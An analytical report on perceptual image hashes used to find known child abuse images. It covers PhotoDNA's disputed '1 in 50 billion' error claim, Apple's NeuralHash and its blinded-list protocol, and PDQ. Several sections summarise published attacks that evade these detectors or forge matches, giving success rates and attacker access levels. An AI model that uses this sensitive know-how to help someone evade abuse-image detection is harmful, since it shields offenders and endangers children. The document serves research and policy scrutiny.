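| Heavy blur | 270 | 588 | about 3,100 |

If all 96 bits behaved like fair, independent coin tosses, the first accidental match would be expected after about $2^{48}$ pictures, or 281 trillion. On pictures without people, the bits came close to this ideal. On unaltered faces, 30 of the 96 bits had the value 1 less than 35 per cent or more than 65 per cent of the time, and on heavily blurred faces 61 did. This bias alone would lower the expected number for unaltered faces to about 12 trillion pictures. It dropped much further, to 70,000, because the bits also depended on one another. About 14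 per cent of the pairs of bits agreed or disagreed more often than independent bits should, compared with 0.2 per cent for pictures without people. Faces have much in common, and the network gave many of them similar descriptions.

NeuralHash also missed between 47 and 77 per cent of the duplicates, depending on the version of the set. Apple's plans allowed for near matches, which would have reduced the misses but added false matches. Apple engineers have said that the system would flag an account only after about 30 matches, so one false match would not have led to an accusation. Apple told the researchers that it had reproduced all their results. A revised NeuralHash that appeared on Apple computers around the end of 2023 again produced 12 false matches on unaltered faces, and more than 1,000 on heavily blurred ones.

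### Why 1,152 bits behave like 34

Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel summarise the rate of accidental matches as an effective hash length, which is the length in bits of an ideal hash with the same rate. An ideal hash of $n'$ bits assigns each picture one of $2^{n'}$ values at random, so two different pictures share a value with probability $2^{-n'}$.

Take a collection of $N$ different pictures. Any one of them avoids matching all the others with probability $(1-2^{-n'})^{N-1}$. The expected number of pictures that match at least one other, $q$, is therefore

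$$q = N\left(1-\left(1-2^{-n'}\right)^{N-1}\right)$$

The researchers counted $q$ in their experiment and solved for the length:

$$n' = -\log_2\left(1-\left(1-\frac{q}{N}\right)^{\frac{1}{N-1}}\right)$$

Removing the duplicates left $N = 202{,}599 - 4{,}629 = 197{,}970$ pictures. At threshold 150, two pictures were involved in a false match, so $q = 2$ and $n'$ is 34.2. At threshold 175, $q = 64$ and $n'$ is 29.2. The figure for NeuralHash on unaltered faces is about 31 bits.

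When false matches are rare, there is an easier way to get the same answer. The collection contains

$$\frac{197{,}970 \times 197{,}969}{2} \approx 19.6 \text{ billion}$$

pairs. One false match in 19.6 billion pairs is what a random number of 34.2 bits would give, because $2^{34.2}$ is about 19.6 billion. With 32 false matches there is one for every 612 million pairs, and $2^{29.2}$ is about 612 million.

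The 34 bits describe how often ordinary photographs of faces match by chance. They are not comparable with the 32 bits of TEA1's shortened key, which measure the work facing an attacker, because an attacker who knows the function does not have to rely on chance matches.

The 34-bit figure also depends on a single pair of photographs. If false matches occur at random, a standard 95 per cent interval around one observed event runs from 0.03 to 5.6 expected events. The true rate could be anywhere from one in 3.5 billion pairs to one in nearly 800 billion, or about 32 to 40 bits. The estimate for threshold 175 is more certain because it uses 32 events. The researchers also checked that their formula predicted the number of matches at 175 and at a looser threshold of 220, but they considered the same check meaningless at 150.

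### The claim of one error in 50 billion

The best-known claim about PhotoDNA's accuracy began as a requirement. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel quote four conditions that Microsoft, NCMEC and Farid set in 2008 for any technology of this kind. The technology had to analyse an image in under two milliseconds, wrongly classify an image as child pornography no more than once in 50 billion, correctly classify at least 99 per cent, and reveal no identifiable image content.

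In SafeToNet Foundation's *Digital Crime Scenes* (2021), a podcast interview, Farid agreed that these criteria had been "set up to fail" and said that any one of them would have been impossible then, "and even today". He added that the companies had been trying to solve the wrong problem, so he may have meant the wider task of recognising any abuse image, including new ones. His remark makes the later history of the number odd, though he was not admitting that PhotoDNA misses its target.

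In his 2019 testimony Farid told Congress that PhotoDNA's hashing had "an expected error rate of approximately 1 in 50 billion", but he did not say how the figure was obtained. Four years later the European Commission told the European Parliament and the Council that the rate was "estimated at no more than 1 in 50 billion, based on testing". Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel trace the figure to Farid's testimony, which describes no tests. The figure began as a condition set before PhotoDNA existed, and was later presented as an expected rate and then, officially, as a test result. The Commission was writing under an EU law that requires it to consider progress in reducing false positives, a requirement it repeats in its second report.

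Steinebach cites an even stronger claim from an NCMEC study, a false positive rate of less than one in a trillion. He suspects that it mixes measurements with mathematical assumptions.

Whether the new study refutes the "1 in 50 billion" figure depends on what the 50 billion refers to. The table gives three possible rates calculated from the same data. The last row assumes a reference list of a million images, which is about the size of the IWF's list.

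| One chance of error for each | Threshold 150 | Threshold 175 |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison of two pictures | 1 in 19.6 billion | 1 in 612 million |
| Picture compared with all the others in the study | 1 in 99,000 | 1 in 3,100 |
| Upload checked against a million reference images | 1 in 19,600 | 1 in 610 |

If the claim is about single comparisons, the results at threshold 150 are consistent with it. The measured rate there is two and a half times the claimed one, but it is based on one event, which is not enough to distinguish one in 20 billion from one in 50 billion. At threshold 175 the measured rate is about 80 times the claimed one, which is too large a difference to be due to chance.

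The wording does not fit that reading, however, because the 2008 condition limits how often the technology may "misclassify an image", and a service classifies an image only after checking it against the whole list. Farid's testimony also supports a per-image rate. He compared PhotoDNA with a Facebook system that mistook broccoli for marijuana, or the reverse, about one time in ten, and said that artificial intelligence would have to improve by nine orders of magnitude to compete. Facebook's figure was an error rate per image, so the comparison makes sense only if PhotoDNA's was too.

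The right figure for that reading is the one for uploads. If a single comparison goes wrong with probability $p$ and the list has $M$ entries, the chance that an innocent upload matches at least one of them is

$$1-(1-p)^M \approx Mp$$

as long as $Mp$ is small. With $p$ at one in 19.6 billion and a million entries, the result is one in 19,600. The claimed rate is about 2.5 million times lower. Farid put Facebook's traffic at some one billion uploads a day. At one error in 50 billion uploads, Facebook would see a false match every 50 days. At one in 19,600 it would see about 51,000 a day.

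That last number treats every upload and every reference image as a celebrity portrait, so it is not a forecast. Pictures of food, documents and landscapes are less likely to resemble anything on the list. A service can also choose a stricter threshold than 150, though it will then miss more copies. The study would have recorded no false matches with a threshold below 144. But even zero false matches in 19.6 billion pairs could only have shown, with 95 per cent confidence, that the false-match rate is below one in about 6.5 billion comparisons. With a million references, that still allows one false match in 6,500 uploads.

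Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel read the claimed rate of one in 50 billion as a rate per image, and compare it with false positive rates of between one in 1,000 and more than one in ten. The highest of these are projections for collections of 100 million pictures, in which 0.5 per cent of the pictures would have a false match at threshold 150 and 16 per cent at threshold 175. Those projections assume that each picture is compared with all the others. PhotoDNA compares an upload only with the reference list, so the figures would apply to a list of 100 million images. For a list of one million, the same formula gives 0.005 per cent and 0.16 per cent, which are still far above the claimed rate.

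They also consider their estimates consistent with a figure from Meta, Facebook's owner, which reported a false positive rate of 0.12 per cent after appeals in 2024. Meta's figure probably has a different denominator. Users appeal against decisions on flagged items, so a rate after appeals would normally be the share of flagged items that turned out to be innocent. If very few uploads were illegal, that share could be high even for a detector that flagged only one innocent upload in a billion.

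A company could test the claim directly. To show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one upload in 50 billion produces a false match, it would need to check about 150 billion innocent uploads and find no false matches. At a billion uploads a day, that would take five months, and the company would have to review every match carefully. The largest platforms may already have suitable records. As far as Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel know, no independent and rigorous evaluation has confirmed the claim.

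### What secrecy cost and what it may have bought

The clearest drawback of PhotoDNA's secrecy is the unsupported error rate. Legislators in Washington and Brussels were given that rate while they were considering how far companies should scan private messages, and outsiders had no authorised way to check it. Steinebach notes that most evaluations of PhotoDNA came from its users and were never published.

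Microsoft could have avoided this problem without revealing the design, because legislators needed only the test results, which Microsoft also kept secret. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel measured the error rate with output access alone. A supervised service that returned hashes or distances for researchers' test pictures would have been enough, together with the threshold that companies use. The service would have had to limit queries, because an evader could use the same answers. The outside review of Skipjack was a similar arrangement.

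A second claim also went without a proper public test. Farid said in his testimony that no identifying information can be extracted from a PhotoDNA signature, and argued from this that phones could safely send signatures alongside encrypted messages. Athalye's neural network cast doubt on the claim in 2021, but Steinebach wondered whether the reconstructed pictures came from the hash or from the network's training images. The 2026 attack uses the mathematics of the function to recover rough shapes, which appears to answer that objection. By then organisations had been exchanging hashes of abuse images for years, believing that nobody could reverse them. Rough shapes may not identify a child, but the people who shared the hashes could not have known how much information they revealed.

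On the other hand, more than sixteen years passed between the first use of PhotoDNA and the first public analysis of its full design, and in that time companies used it to find tens of millions of abuse images. If Microsoft had published the function in 2009, cryptographers would probably have found its weaknesses much sooner, and someone might have turned their results into a tool that any offender could use. The cryptographers might also have helped Microsoft design a better hash before hundreds of companies and several large databases depended on this one.

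Secrecy's contribution to PhotoDNA's success is hard to judge because it depends on how many offenders would have used the design to evade detection if they had known it. Farid, Steinebach and the Belgian researchers give no figures for how often people who share abuse images deliberately try to get past the hash. Millions of matches a year show that many people shared known images without disguising them successfully, but the number of reports cannot settle the question because it excludes copies that evade PhotoDNA.

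The one case of deliberate evasion that Farid describes involved a different kind of material, a video of a terrorist attack. After a terrorist livestreamed his attack on two mosques in Christchurch in 2019, Facebook removed 1.5 million copies of the video in 24 hours, 1.2 million at upload. It reported that a core group had worked together to keep uploading versions edited to defeat its detection. Many other people unintentionally made the video harder to match, for example by filming a screen.

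## Apple's NeuralHash: a detector installed on users' phones

In August 2021 Apple proposed to scan photographs on its customers' phones for known images of child sexual abuse before the phones uploaded them to iCloud Photos, its online storage service. This approach, called client-side scanning, gives up the secrecy that Microsoft relied on as PhotoDNA's main protection, because any attacker can buy a phone and reverse-engineer its software. Apple's plan combined a hash that outsiders could inspect, a reference list hidden by a cryptographic key, and a second, secret hash on Apple's servers.

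### From photograph to report

Apple (2021) explained in a security review of the system that it could not legally hold the images, so child-safety organisations such as NCMEC would compute the hashes for the reference list. Apple would keep only the hashes that at least two organisations, under different governments, had submitted independently.

Apple would then blind the list, meaning scramble it with a secret number, before sending it to phones. *The Apple PSI System* (Bhowmick, Boneh and colleagues, 2021) describes the method, a form of private set intersection, which lets two parties find the items their lists have in common without showing each other the rest. Anyone can multiply a point on an elliptic curve by a whole number, but nobody knows a practical way to recover the number from the result. The protocol converts each listed hash $x$ into a point $H(x)$ on such a curve, and Apple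 multiplies it by the secret number $\alpha$. Phones receive the products $\alpha H(x)$ and a point $L = \alpha G$, where $G$ is a fixed public point.

NeuralHash runs on the phone, where it uses a neural network to reduce a photograph to 128 numbers and then reduces those to 96 bits. It is supposed to give similar pictures identical hashes, whereas PhotoDNA gives them similar ones. Caudill (2021) points out that this simplifies the encrypted comparison, which only has to test whether two hashes are equal.

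Suppose the photograph's hash is $y$, and $P$ is the entry at the place on the blinded list where $y$ would be. (The full protocol looks in two places.) The phone picks two random numbers, $\beta$ and $\gamma$, and computes

$$Q = \beta H(y) + \gamma G \qquad\text{and}\qquad S = \beta P + \gamma L$$

It derives an encryption key from $S$, uses it to lock a small file called a safety voucher, and sends the voucher to Apple with $Q$. Apple multiplies $Q$ by its secret number:

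$$\alpha Q = \beta\,\alpha H(y) + \gamma\,\alpha G = \beta\,\alpha H(y) + \gamma L$$

If the photograph is on the list, $P$ is $\alpha H(y)$, so Apple's result equals $S$ and opens the voucher. Otherwise the result is unrelated to $S$ and does not open the voucher. The phone does the same work in both cases and cannot distinguish them, because it does not have $\alpha$.

A match removes only the outer layer of encryption. An inner layer protects the voucher's contents, which include a low-resolution copy of the picture. Each matching voucher supplies one share of the key to the inner layer. Apple would have needed about 30 shares to recover the key, just as two points are needed to determine a straight line. Phones would also have sent dummy matches so that Apple could not count the real ones before they reached that threshold.

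Once an account passed the threshold, Apple's servers would open its matching vouchers and test the small pictures in them with a second perceptual hash, which Apple did not identify. Employees would look at the pictures that also matched under this hash. If they saw child abuse, they would disable the account and report it to NCMEC.

| Part | Location | Public or hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Matching protocol | Phone and server | Public |
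| NeuralHash | Phone | Unpublished, but anyone could extract it |
| Reference list | Phone | Hidden by blinding, except for its length |
| Blinding key $\alpha$ | Server | Secret |
| Threshold of about 30 | Phone | Public |
| Which photographs match | Server | Hidden from the user, and blurred for Apple below the threshold |
| Second hash | Server | Secret |
| Human review | Apple's staff | Public rules, private decisions |

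The blinding follows Kerckhoffs's principle, since Apple published the protocol and kept only the key $\alpha$ secret. But the key protects the list and doesn't make NeuralHash better at recognising pictures. An evader would have had white-box access to the hash but not even verdict access to the whole system, because the phone never learns whether a picture matched. Bhowmick and colleagues insisted on this because a user who could see the number of matches could add test pictures and work out what was on the list. They did not try to stop a dishonest user's phone from concealing some of its pictures, which they thought a phone could always do.

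### Why 30 matches

Apple had compared 100 million ordinary photographs with NCMEC's list and found three false matches. It assumed a worse rate of one in a million and wanted the chance of wrongly flagging any given account to be below one in a trillion. Eric Rescorla, a security engineer who writes the blog Educated Guesswork, noted in *More on Apple's Client-side CSAM Scanning* that one can work out from these figures how large a photo library Apple had in mind. If false matches are independent, a library of $N$ photographs has $\lambda = N/10^6$ of them on average, and the chance of 30 or more is

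$$\sum_{k=30}^{\infty} \frac{e^{-\lambda}\lambda^k}{k!}$$

This reaches one in a trillion when $\lambda$ is about 5.8, which corresponds to a library of about 5.8 million photographs. Few people have nearly that many. Apple described its safety margin as two orders of magnitude, although one in a million is only 33 times the rate it had measured. It also found no false matches among about 500,000 pornographic pictures, but a test of that size can only show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the rate is below one in 167,000.

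The assumption that accidental matches are independent is the weaker one. People often take ten or twenty almost identical pictures in a row, and NeuralHash is meant to give such pictures the same hash. The protocol counts photographs, not distinct hashes, so one burst that matched by accident could supply most of the 30 matches. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel found that accidental matches are far more common among faces than among other pictures. The later checks would probably have caught such errors, but the figure of one in a trillion was supposed to hold before anyone looked at the pictures.

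### Less than two weeks

Apple announced the plan on 5 August, according to New America's *A Technical Explainer on Apple’s Concerning Privacy Changes* (2021). Apple's first documents described NeuralHash only in outline. MacRumors' *Apple Outlines Security and Privacy of CSAM Detection System in New Document* (2021) reported that Apple published the security review, which gave the threshold of 30, on 13 August. The review also introduced the second hash.

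On 17 or 18 August (press reports differ), a GitHub user called Asuhariet Ygvar published a working reconstruction of NeuralHash, extracted from iOS 14.3. Apple had released that version in December 2020, and the function had gone unnoticed on phones for eight months. Ygvar's reconstruction appeared less than two weeks after people had a reason to look for it. Within hours of its publication, another user, Cory Cornelius, produced two completely different pictures with the same hash.

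Apple told the news site Motherboard that Ygvar had analysed a generic version of NeuralHash, not the final one. 9to5Mac's *Apple CSAM system tricked, but easy to guard against* reports that Apple also denied having meant the algorithm to be secret, and pointed to the second hash on its servers. The security review supports Apple on the secrecy point, since it had stated days before the extraction that NeuralHash was part of the operating system and that "security researchers can verify that it behaves as described". But Apple had not published the details researchers needed to verify this, so they had to reverse-engineer the code first.

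Cornelius's pictures were also not enough to forge a match in Apple's system. The blinding prevents a forger from reading target hashes off the phone, though anyone who already has a listed image can compute its hash with NeuralHash. A forger who had the target hashes would still have to get more than 30 forged pictures into the victim's iCloud library and past the second hash, and a reviewer would then see that they were harmless. Nicholas Weaver, a researcher at the International Computer Science Institute in Berkeley, concluded that NeuralHash did not need to be secret, because a forger could do no more than "annoy Apple's response team with some garbage images".

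Bruce Schneier disagreed, writing in *Apple’s NeuralHash Algorithm Has Been Reverse-Engineered* (Schneier on Security, 2021) that Apple never seemed to have considered how adversaries would treat the system as a whole. That is unfair about forgery, since Apple had described the second hash five days earlier as a defence against deliberately altered pictures. It is a better criticism of Apple's approach to evasion. In *What does the NeuralHash collision mean?*, Rescorla identified three of Apple's countermeasures against forgery (the blinded list, the second hash and human review) but no clear one against evasion.

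### Attacks with the extracted network

*Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2021) was the first large study of these weaknesses. The researchers took the network and its parameters from a Mac and ran four kinds of experiment, all on ordinary photographs.

| Experiment | What the attacker knew | Pictures tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forged matches | Design, parameters and a list of target hashes | 10,000 | 90.81% succeeded |
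| Evasion, changes allowed anywhere | Design and parameters | 10,000 | 100% succeeded |
| Evasion, two versions with restricted changes | Design and parameters | 10,000 each | 99.95% and 98.21% succeeded |
| Ordinary edits | Nothing | 1,281,167 | From 1–2% to about 37% of bits changed on average |
| Guessing a picture's subject from its hash | Hashes of labelled example pictures | 50,000 | 4.34% correct, against 0.1% by chance |

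For the forgeries, the team hashed 20,580 photographs of dogs and used the hashes as a stand-in for the reference list. It then tried to alter each test picture so that its hash matched one of these. Successful forgeries took an average of about 1,190 rounds of automatic adjustment. At the measured success rate, a forger would need about 34 attempts to produce 31 matching pictures, so a threshold of 30 adds little work. The program always aimed for the listed hash that was already closest to the picture's own, which made the task easier. A forger who knew only a few listed hashes would have less choice and might succeed less often. Some of the forgeries also had conspicuous patches of colour.

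The evasion experiments counted a change to a single one of the hash's 96 bits as a success. Such a change might not be enough to evade a detector that tolerates small differences. Apple's published protocol tests only for equality, so Apple would have had to store several hashes for each image to allow near matches. Rescorla thought Apple might have to do something like this anyway, because different devices can compute slightly different hashes for the same picture. More tolerance would not have helped much, however. The team repeated the first attack, requiring larger and larger changes until more than half the bits had to differ, and it still succeeded every time with only a slight loss of visual quality. The hashes of two unrelated pictures differ in about half their bits, so by that point the hashes no longer showed that the altered picture came from the original.

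Struppek and colleagues tested the extracted version of NeuralHash, not the one Apple said it would deploy, and they could not test the second hash, so their forgeries are limited evidence about the complete system. These limits matter less for evasion, because a picture that fails to match NeuralHash never reaches the second hash or a reviewer.

The ordinary edits are the most relevant to secrecy because they require no knowledge of the hash. NeuralHash handled some common edits well and others, available in any image editor, badly. Keeping the network secret would not have prevented these failures, but it would have left evaders unsure which edits worked. They would have stayed unsure because Apple's matching protocol gave no feedback.

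The last experiment tested whether a hash reveals anything about its picture. A simple classifier, given only the 96 bits, chose among 1,000 possible subjects. It was usually wrong, but was right about 43 times as often as chance. With 85 broader categories, the right one was among its ten best guesses 39 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent by chance. One hash therefore reveals little, but many hashes from one person's library could indicate what that person photographs.

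### Easier forgery in exchange for harder evasion

In *Perceptual versus cryptographic hashes for CSAM scanning*, Rescorla attributed these results to a tradeoff between preventing forgery and preventing evasion. If a detector used a cryptographic hash, the kind programmers use to check files, nobody could forge a match, even with full knowledge of the design. But anyone could evade the detector by changing one pixel. A perceptual hash makes evasion harder, but it also lets a forger approach a target hash step by step, because small changes to a picture tend to produce small changes in the numbers behind its hash.

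| Type of hash | Evasion | Forged match |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic, design public | Trivial | Practically impossible |
| Perceptual, design secret | Harder | Hard |
| Perceptual, design known | Easy | Easy for someone who knows a listed hash |

A perceptual hash is therefore a good choice for a server that keeps the hash's design secret. On a phone, an attacker can extract the design, and the detector may have the disadvantages of both types. Struppek and colleagues' white-box results support this, although their tests with ordinary edits show that a secret perceptual hash has weaknesses too.

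The trade can still be worthwhile if few people try to evade the detector. A perceptual hash catches copies that people have cropped or resized for innocent reasons, whether or not its design is known. Rescorla doubted that evaders would attack NeuralHash, since they could avoid it by not using iCloud Photos. He suggested checking how many of the images caught by existing detectors are exact copies of the original file. If nearly all are, a cryptographic hash would work almost as well, and Apple would not need the second hash or the human reviewers. He knew of no public data on this. Companies that run PhotoDNA would have to supply the figure, which they could do without revealing anything about how PhotoDNA works.

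Apple could also have revised NeuralHash from time to time. A new version might catch pictures that people had altered to get past the old one, so an evader would have to worry about future versions too. But each revision would require new hashes for the whole reference list and new software for every phone, and Rescorla did not expect Apple to revise it often.

### Keeping part of the detector on the server

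The second hash is closer to a replaceable key. Rescorla argued that it had to be secret, because otherwise a forger could make a picture that matched both hashes. If it leaked, Apple could choose another one without updating users' software and ask the child-safety organisations, which hold the original images, to compute new fingerprints.

The second hash also had to fail on different pictures from NeuralHash, and there is little evidence on whether it did. Brad Dwyer of the computer vision company Roboflow ran Cornelius's two pictures through CLIP, an OpenAI neural network that describes what an image contains, and CLIP distinguished them easily. But this was a single pair, and Cornelius had not been trying to fool CLIP. Rescorla suggested that Apple publish statistics on how often the two hashes made the same mistakes, which it could do without revealing the second hash.

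A second hash that runs only after the first has matched cannot reduce evasion. Running several hashes side by side, as Farid suggested, can reduce it, because a match on any of them counts. Suppose two hashes each recognise 90 per cent of altered copies and wrongly match one innocent picture in 1,000, and that their errors are independent.

| Rule | Altered copies caught | Innocent pictures matched |
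|---|---|---|
| Both must match (Apple) | $0.9 \times 0.9 = 81\%$ | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Either may match (Farid) | $1 - 0.1 \times 0.1 = 99\%$ | About 1 in 500 |

Apple chose the rule that protects innocent users, which makes sense for a company proposing to search its customers' photographs.

Farid also suggested dividing the hash calculation between phone and server, which deals more directly with Rescorla's problem but would work better against evaders than against forgers. If the phone computes $f$ and the server computes $g$, a picture $x$ has the hash $g(f(x))$. A forger who finds a harmless picture $z$ with $f(z) = f(x)$ has also matched the full hash, because $g(f(z)) = g(f(x))$ whatever $g$ is. An evader has a harder time, because changing $f(x)$ may not change the final hash, and the evader can't compute $g$ to check.

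In the 2021 design, Apple could read nothing about photographs that did not match, but if the calculation were simply split, its server would receive the intermediate result $f(x)$ for every photograph. Farid required that $f(x)$ be impossible to turn back into a picture. It must still contain at least as much information as the hash that the server computes from it, and Struppek and colleagues had shown that even a 96-bit hash reveals something about a photograph's subject. Outside researchers would also be unable to inspect the server's half of the function.

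### The end of the plan

Apple postponed the system in early September 2021, which Farid attributes to pressure from privacy groups, and dropped it in December 2022. No one ever used it to search real accounts, so there is no data on how many people would have tried to evade it or how many innocent users it would have flagged. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel report that NeuralHash itself is still on all Apple devices and that Apple has not disclosed what it is for.

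Much of the criticism was about possible misuse of the list rather than the quality of the hash. Critics worried that a government could have pictures of protests or banned books added to the list, and blinding the list made such additions harder to detect. Publishing the hashes would not solve this, because readers could not tell from a 96-bit hash what the original picture showed. It would also give forgers hashes to match and let offenders check which images were safe to share.

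### Checking a list without revealing it

*Accountable Algorithms* (2017), by Joshua Kroll, Joanna Huey, Ed Felten and colleagues, proposed a general answer to this kind of problem. Felten had defended random keys in the discussion at CERIAS. The paper considers decisions that an authority cannot fully explain in public, such as which tax returns to audit, because tax cheats would exploit the rule if they knew it. The authority can still prove that it has a fixed rule and applies it to everyone.

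The authority first publishes a commitment to the rule, a cryptographic hash $c = h(\text{rule}, r)$ of the rule and a random number $r$. Outsiders cannot read the rule from $c$, and the authority cannot later switch to another rule undetected. For each decision, it can then supply a zero-knowledge proof that the committed rule, applied to the person's data, gives the stated result. The proof convinces anyone that this is true without revealing why. Kroll and colleagues use the term procedural regularity for applying the same committed rule in every case. This rules out secret exceptions but does not ensure that the rule is good.

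Apple planned to publish a cryptographic hash of the blinded list with each version of its software, so that users could compare it with the hash their phones displayed. An auditor could also have visited Apple to confirm that the list contained only hashes that the organisations had submitted. Rescorla found the reasoning sound but the assurance limited. Two governments could each add pictures that the other objected to. Apple could put every country's entries on one worldwide list and sort the matches by country on its servers, conveniently as part of the secret second hash check. Users would have to trust that their phones displayed the correct hash. Rescorla was also surprised that auditors had to visit Apple when a zero-knowledge proof might have let anyone check the list.

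Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer designed three protocols that allow such public checks in *Public Verification for Private Hash Matching* (2023). They describe the protocols as practical, efficient and compatible with existing private matching systems, but each has drawbacks beyond the computing time it requires.

The first protocol certifies that outside groups have approved the list, so users would no longer have to take the company's word for where its entries came from. The groups have to review the material. The certificate cannot show that the images are illegal, since a group might make a mistake or give in to pressure from its government.

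The second protocol lets a service prove that a particular lawful picture is not on the list. The arithmetic of Apple's blinded list gives an idea of how. For a news photograph with hash $y$, the service could publish $B = \alpha H(y)$ and a zero-knowledge proof that it had used the same secret $\alpha$ as in $L = \alpha G$. Anyone could then search the blinded list for $B$. If $B$ is not there, the photograph's hash is not on the original list, and $\alpha$ remains secret.

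Such a proof works only if the public can compute $y$, which is a reason to publish the hash function. Each proof covers only one hash, so a slightly different version of the same photograph could still be listed, as could any picture nobody asked about. The service also has to be selective about the requests it answers, because otherwise an offender could submit altered copies of an illegal image and learn which ones were no longer on the list.

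The third protocol ensures that users eventually find out about false matches on their own pictures. This would have been useful for PhotoDNA, whose error rate outsiders could not check for years, because a service that has to notify people of its mistakes cannot easily hide how many it makes. But the notice comes too late to keep the user's picture private, and the recipient learns from it that a particular hash is on the list, which a forger could exploit. The notices also don't cover illegal images that the detector missed.

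Scheffler and colleagues acknowledge that technology alone cannot show whether the public should trust the list or the software that uses it. Someone must still look at the images, which very few people may legally do. Apple described NCMEC as the only non-governmental organisation in the United States permitted to possess them, so an independent American group has little opportunity to check NCMEC's work.

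## PDQ: a published hash tested alongside secret ones

PDQ is a perceptual hash that Facebook, now part of Meta, published in August 2019 along with its source code. Researchers have since attacked it with the same methods they used on leaked or extracted copies of PhotoDNA and NeuralHash. Their results help show how much a secret design protects a hash once attackers can run it.

### From brightness to 256 bits

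PDQ reduces a picture to its brightness and shrinks it to 64 × 64 pixels. It then applies a discrete cosine transform, which describes the picture as a sum of wave patterns of light and dark, from broad waves to fine ripples. For a single row of $k$ pixels with brightness $x_0, \dots, x_{k-1}$, the strength of wave $i$ is, apart from a constant factor,

$$c_i = \sum_{j=0}^{k-1} x_j \cos\left[\frac{\pi}{k}\left(j+\frac{1}{2}\right)i\right]$$

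PDQ does this across and down the picture. It keeps 16 × 16 = 256 of the resulting numbers, which describe the broad waves, and discards the fine detail that compression and resizing tend to disturb. It also leaves out $i = 0$, where every cosine is 1 and the sum only measures overall brightness.

This solves one problem with the toy hash of four averages, which failed to match a copy 8 levels darker throughout. Subtracting 8 from every pixel changes $c_i$ by 8 times the sum of the cosines, which is zero for every $i \geq 1$. The 256 numbers therefore stay the same, as long as no pixel was close to black.

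In the last step, PDQ finds the median of the 256 numbers and records a 1 for each number above it and a 0 for the rest. The distance between two hashes is the Hamming distance, the number of bit positions where they differ. The hashes of unrelated pictures usually differ in about half of their 256 bits.

### Why Facebook published it

Davis and Rosen (2019) announced the release on Facebook's behalf in *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer*. They wanted to help smaller companies and non-profits find abusive material and to make it easier for organisations to exchange hashes. Facebook was already sharing hashes of terrorist propaganda through an industry group, the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism. An open hash also appealed to some people in law enforcement. In *PDQ & TMK + PDQF*, Dalins, Wilson and Boudry (2019) complained that police outside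 child protection had limited access to an existing matching algorithm, and welcomed the chance to share hashes freely.

Davis and Rosen's only comment on attackers was that Facebook was working with four American universities on ways to detect pictures and videos that people had deliberately altered to get past its systems. They did not discuss whether publishing PDQ would help those people. *Squint Hard Enough* (Prokos, Fendley and colleagues, 2023) reports that PDQ's specification warns users not to expect the hash to resist deliberate attack.

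Soon afterward, two of Facebook's own researchers, Dolhansky and Canton Ferrer, used white-box access to forge exact matches for nearly every pair of pictures and every type of hash they tried. They concluded in *Adversarial collision attacks on image hashing functions* that companies should keep their hashing algorithms secret.

Facebook had published PDQ by then. In 2023 Prokos and colleagues described PDQ and PhotoDNA as the two most widely deployed perceptual hashes, which companies used to scan billions of pictures a year. They also compared how well the two hashes recognised copies of 157 photographs after ordinary edits. At the thresholds they chose, PDQ recognised at least as many copies as PhotoDNA in every group of edits, and neither hash produced a false match.

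### Three studies of the same hash

Jain, Creţu and de Montjoye (2022) tested evasion attacks on PDQ and four simpler hashes in *Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks*. Their attacker could see the hash's output, which they considered realistic for client-side scanning because the hash would run on the attacker's phone. The attacker also knew the detector's distance measure and threshold. The attack made small changes to a picture, checked how the hash changed, and allowed larger changes if the small ones were not enough. It got all 10,000 test pictures past PDQ at each of four thresholds, from 30 bits to 90.

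Jain and colleagues measured visible change as the root-mean-square change per pixel, with black as 0 and white as 1. Even at the threshold of 90, about 73 per cent of the altered pictures had changed by no more than 0.10. They call such changes imperceptible, which seems generous, since 0.10 is about 25 of the 255 brightness levels. They note that PDQ seemed to require the most noticeable changes of the five hashes.

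Prokos and colleagues concentrated on forged matches. They took 30 pairs of photographs and altered one picture in each pair until its hash matched the other's. The attacker again had output access, through Facebook's code for PDQ and a leaked copy of PhotoDNA. The attack on PDQ worked for all 30 pairs within about three hours. The best version of the attack on PhotoDNA worked for 27 and took about four hours. Prokos and colleagues still consider PDQ somewhat more robust, because forgeries against it needed almost twice as much change to the picture.

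Forging a match was fairly easy because a picture counted as a match if its hash came within 90 bits of the target's. In one example, the two photographs' hashes started 112 bits apart, so the program had to bring them only 22 bits closer. With more time, it could produce an exact match for every PDQ pair, but those pictures were very noisy.

In *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks*, Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues (2024) found PDQ, PhotoDNA and NeuralHash notably robust and called the earlier studies' criticism unjustified. Their attacker also had output access, but could make only 5,000 queries per picture and had to change each picture by less than 0.10. An evasion counted only if at least 30 per cent of the hash's bits changed. Under these rules, their best attack got one picture in 100 past PDQ. No attempt to forge a match came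 within 10 per cent of the target's bits for any of the three hashes.

| Attack on PDQ | Jain and colleagues | Prokos and colleagues | Madden and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Evasion | Forged match | Evasion |
| Attacker's access | Output | Output | Output |
| Pictures | 10,000 | 30 pairs | 100 |
| Queries per picture | Up to 8 million | About 600,000 | Up to 5,000 |
| Limit on visible change | None | None | Below 0.10 |
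| What counts as success | More than 30, 70, 85 or 90 bits from the original | Within 90 bits of the target | At least 77 bits from the original |
| Success rate | 100% | 100% | 1% |

### Why the results conflict

The limit on visible change explains only part of the difference between 100 per cent and 1 per cent. Applying Madden and colleagues' limit to Jain and colleagues' results at the threshold of 90 lowers the success rate from 100 to about 73 per cent. Most of the remaining difference probably comes from the number of queries, since Jain and colleagues allowed up to 1,600 times as many. Some of it may come from the different attack programs the two teams used.

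Madden and colleagues call their query limit realistic, but they also say that slow hashing programs limited how many queries they could make. An evader with a copy of the function has no such limit and can leave a computer running overnight. The limit would suit an online service that returned hashes but restricted how often anyone could request them. Madden and colleagues justify testing without knowledge of the design by saying that such hashes are proprietary, which is not true of PDQ.

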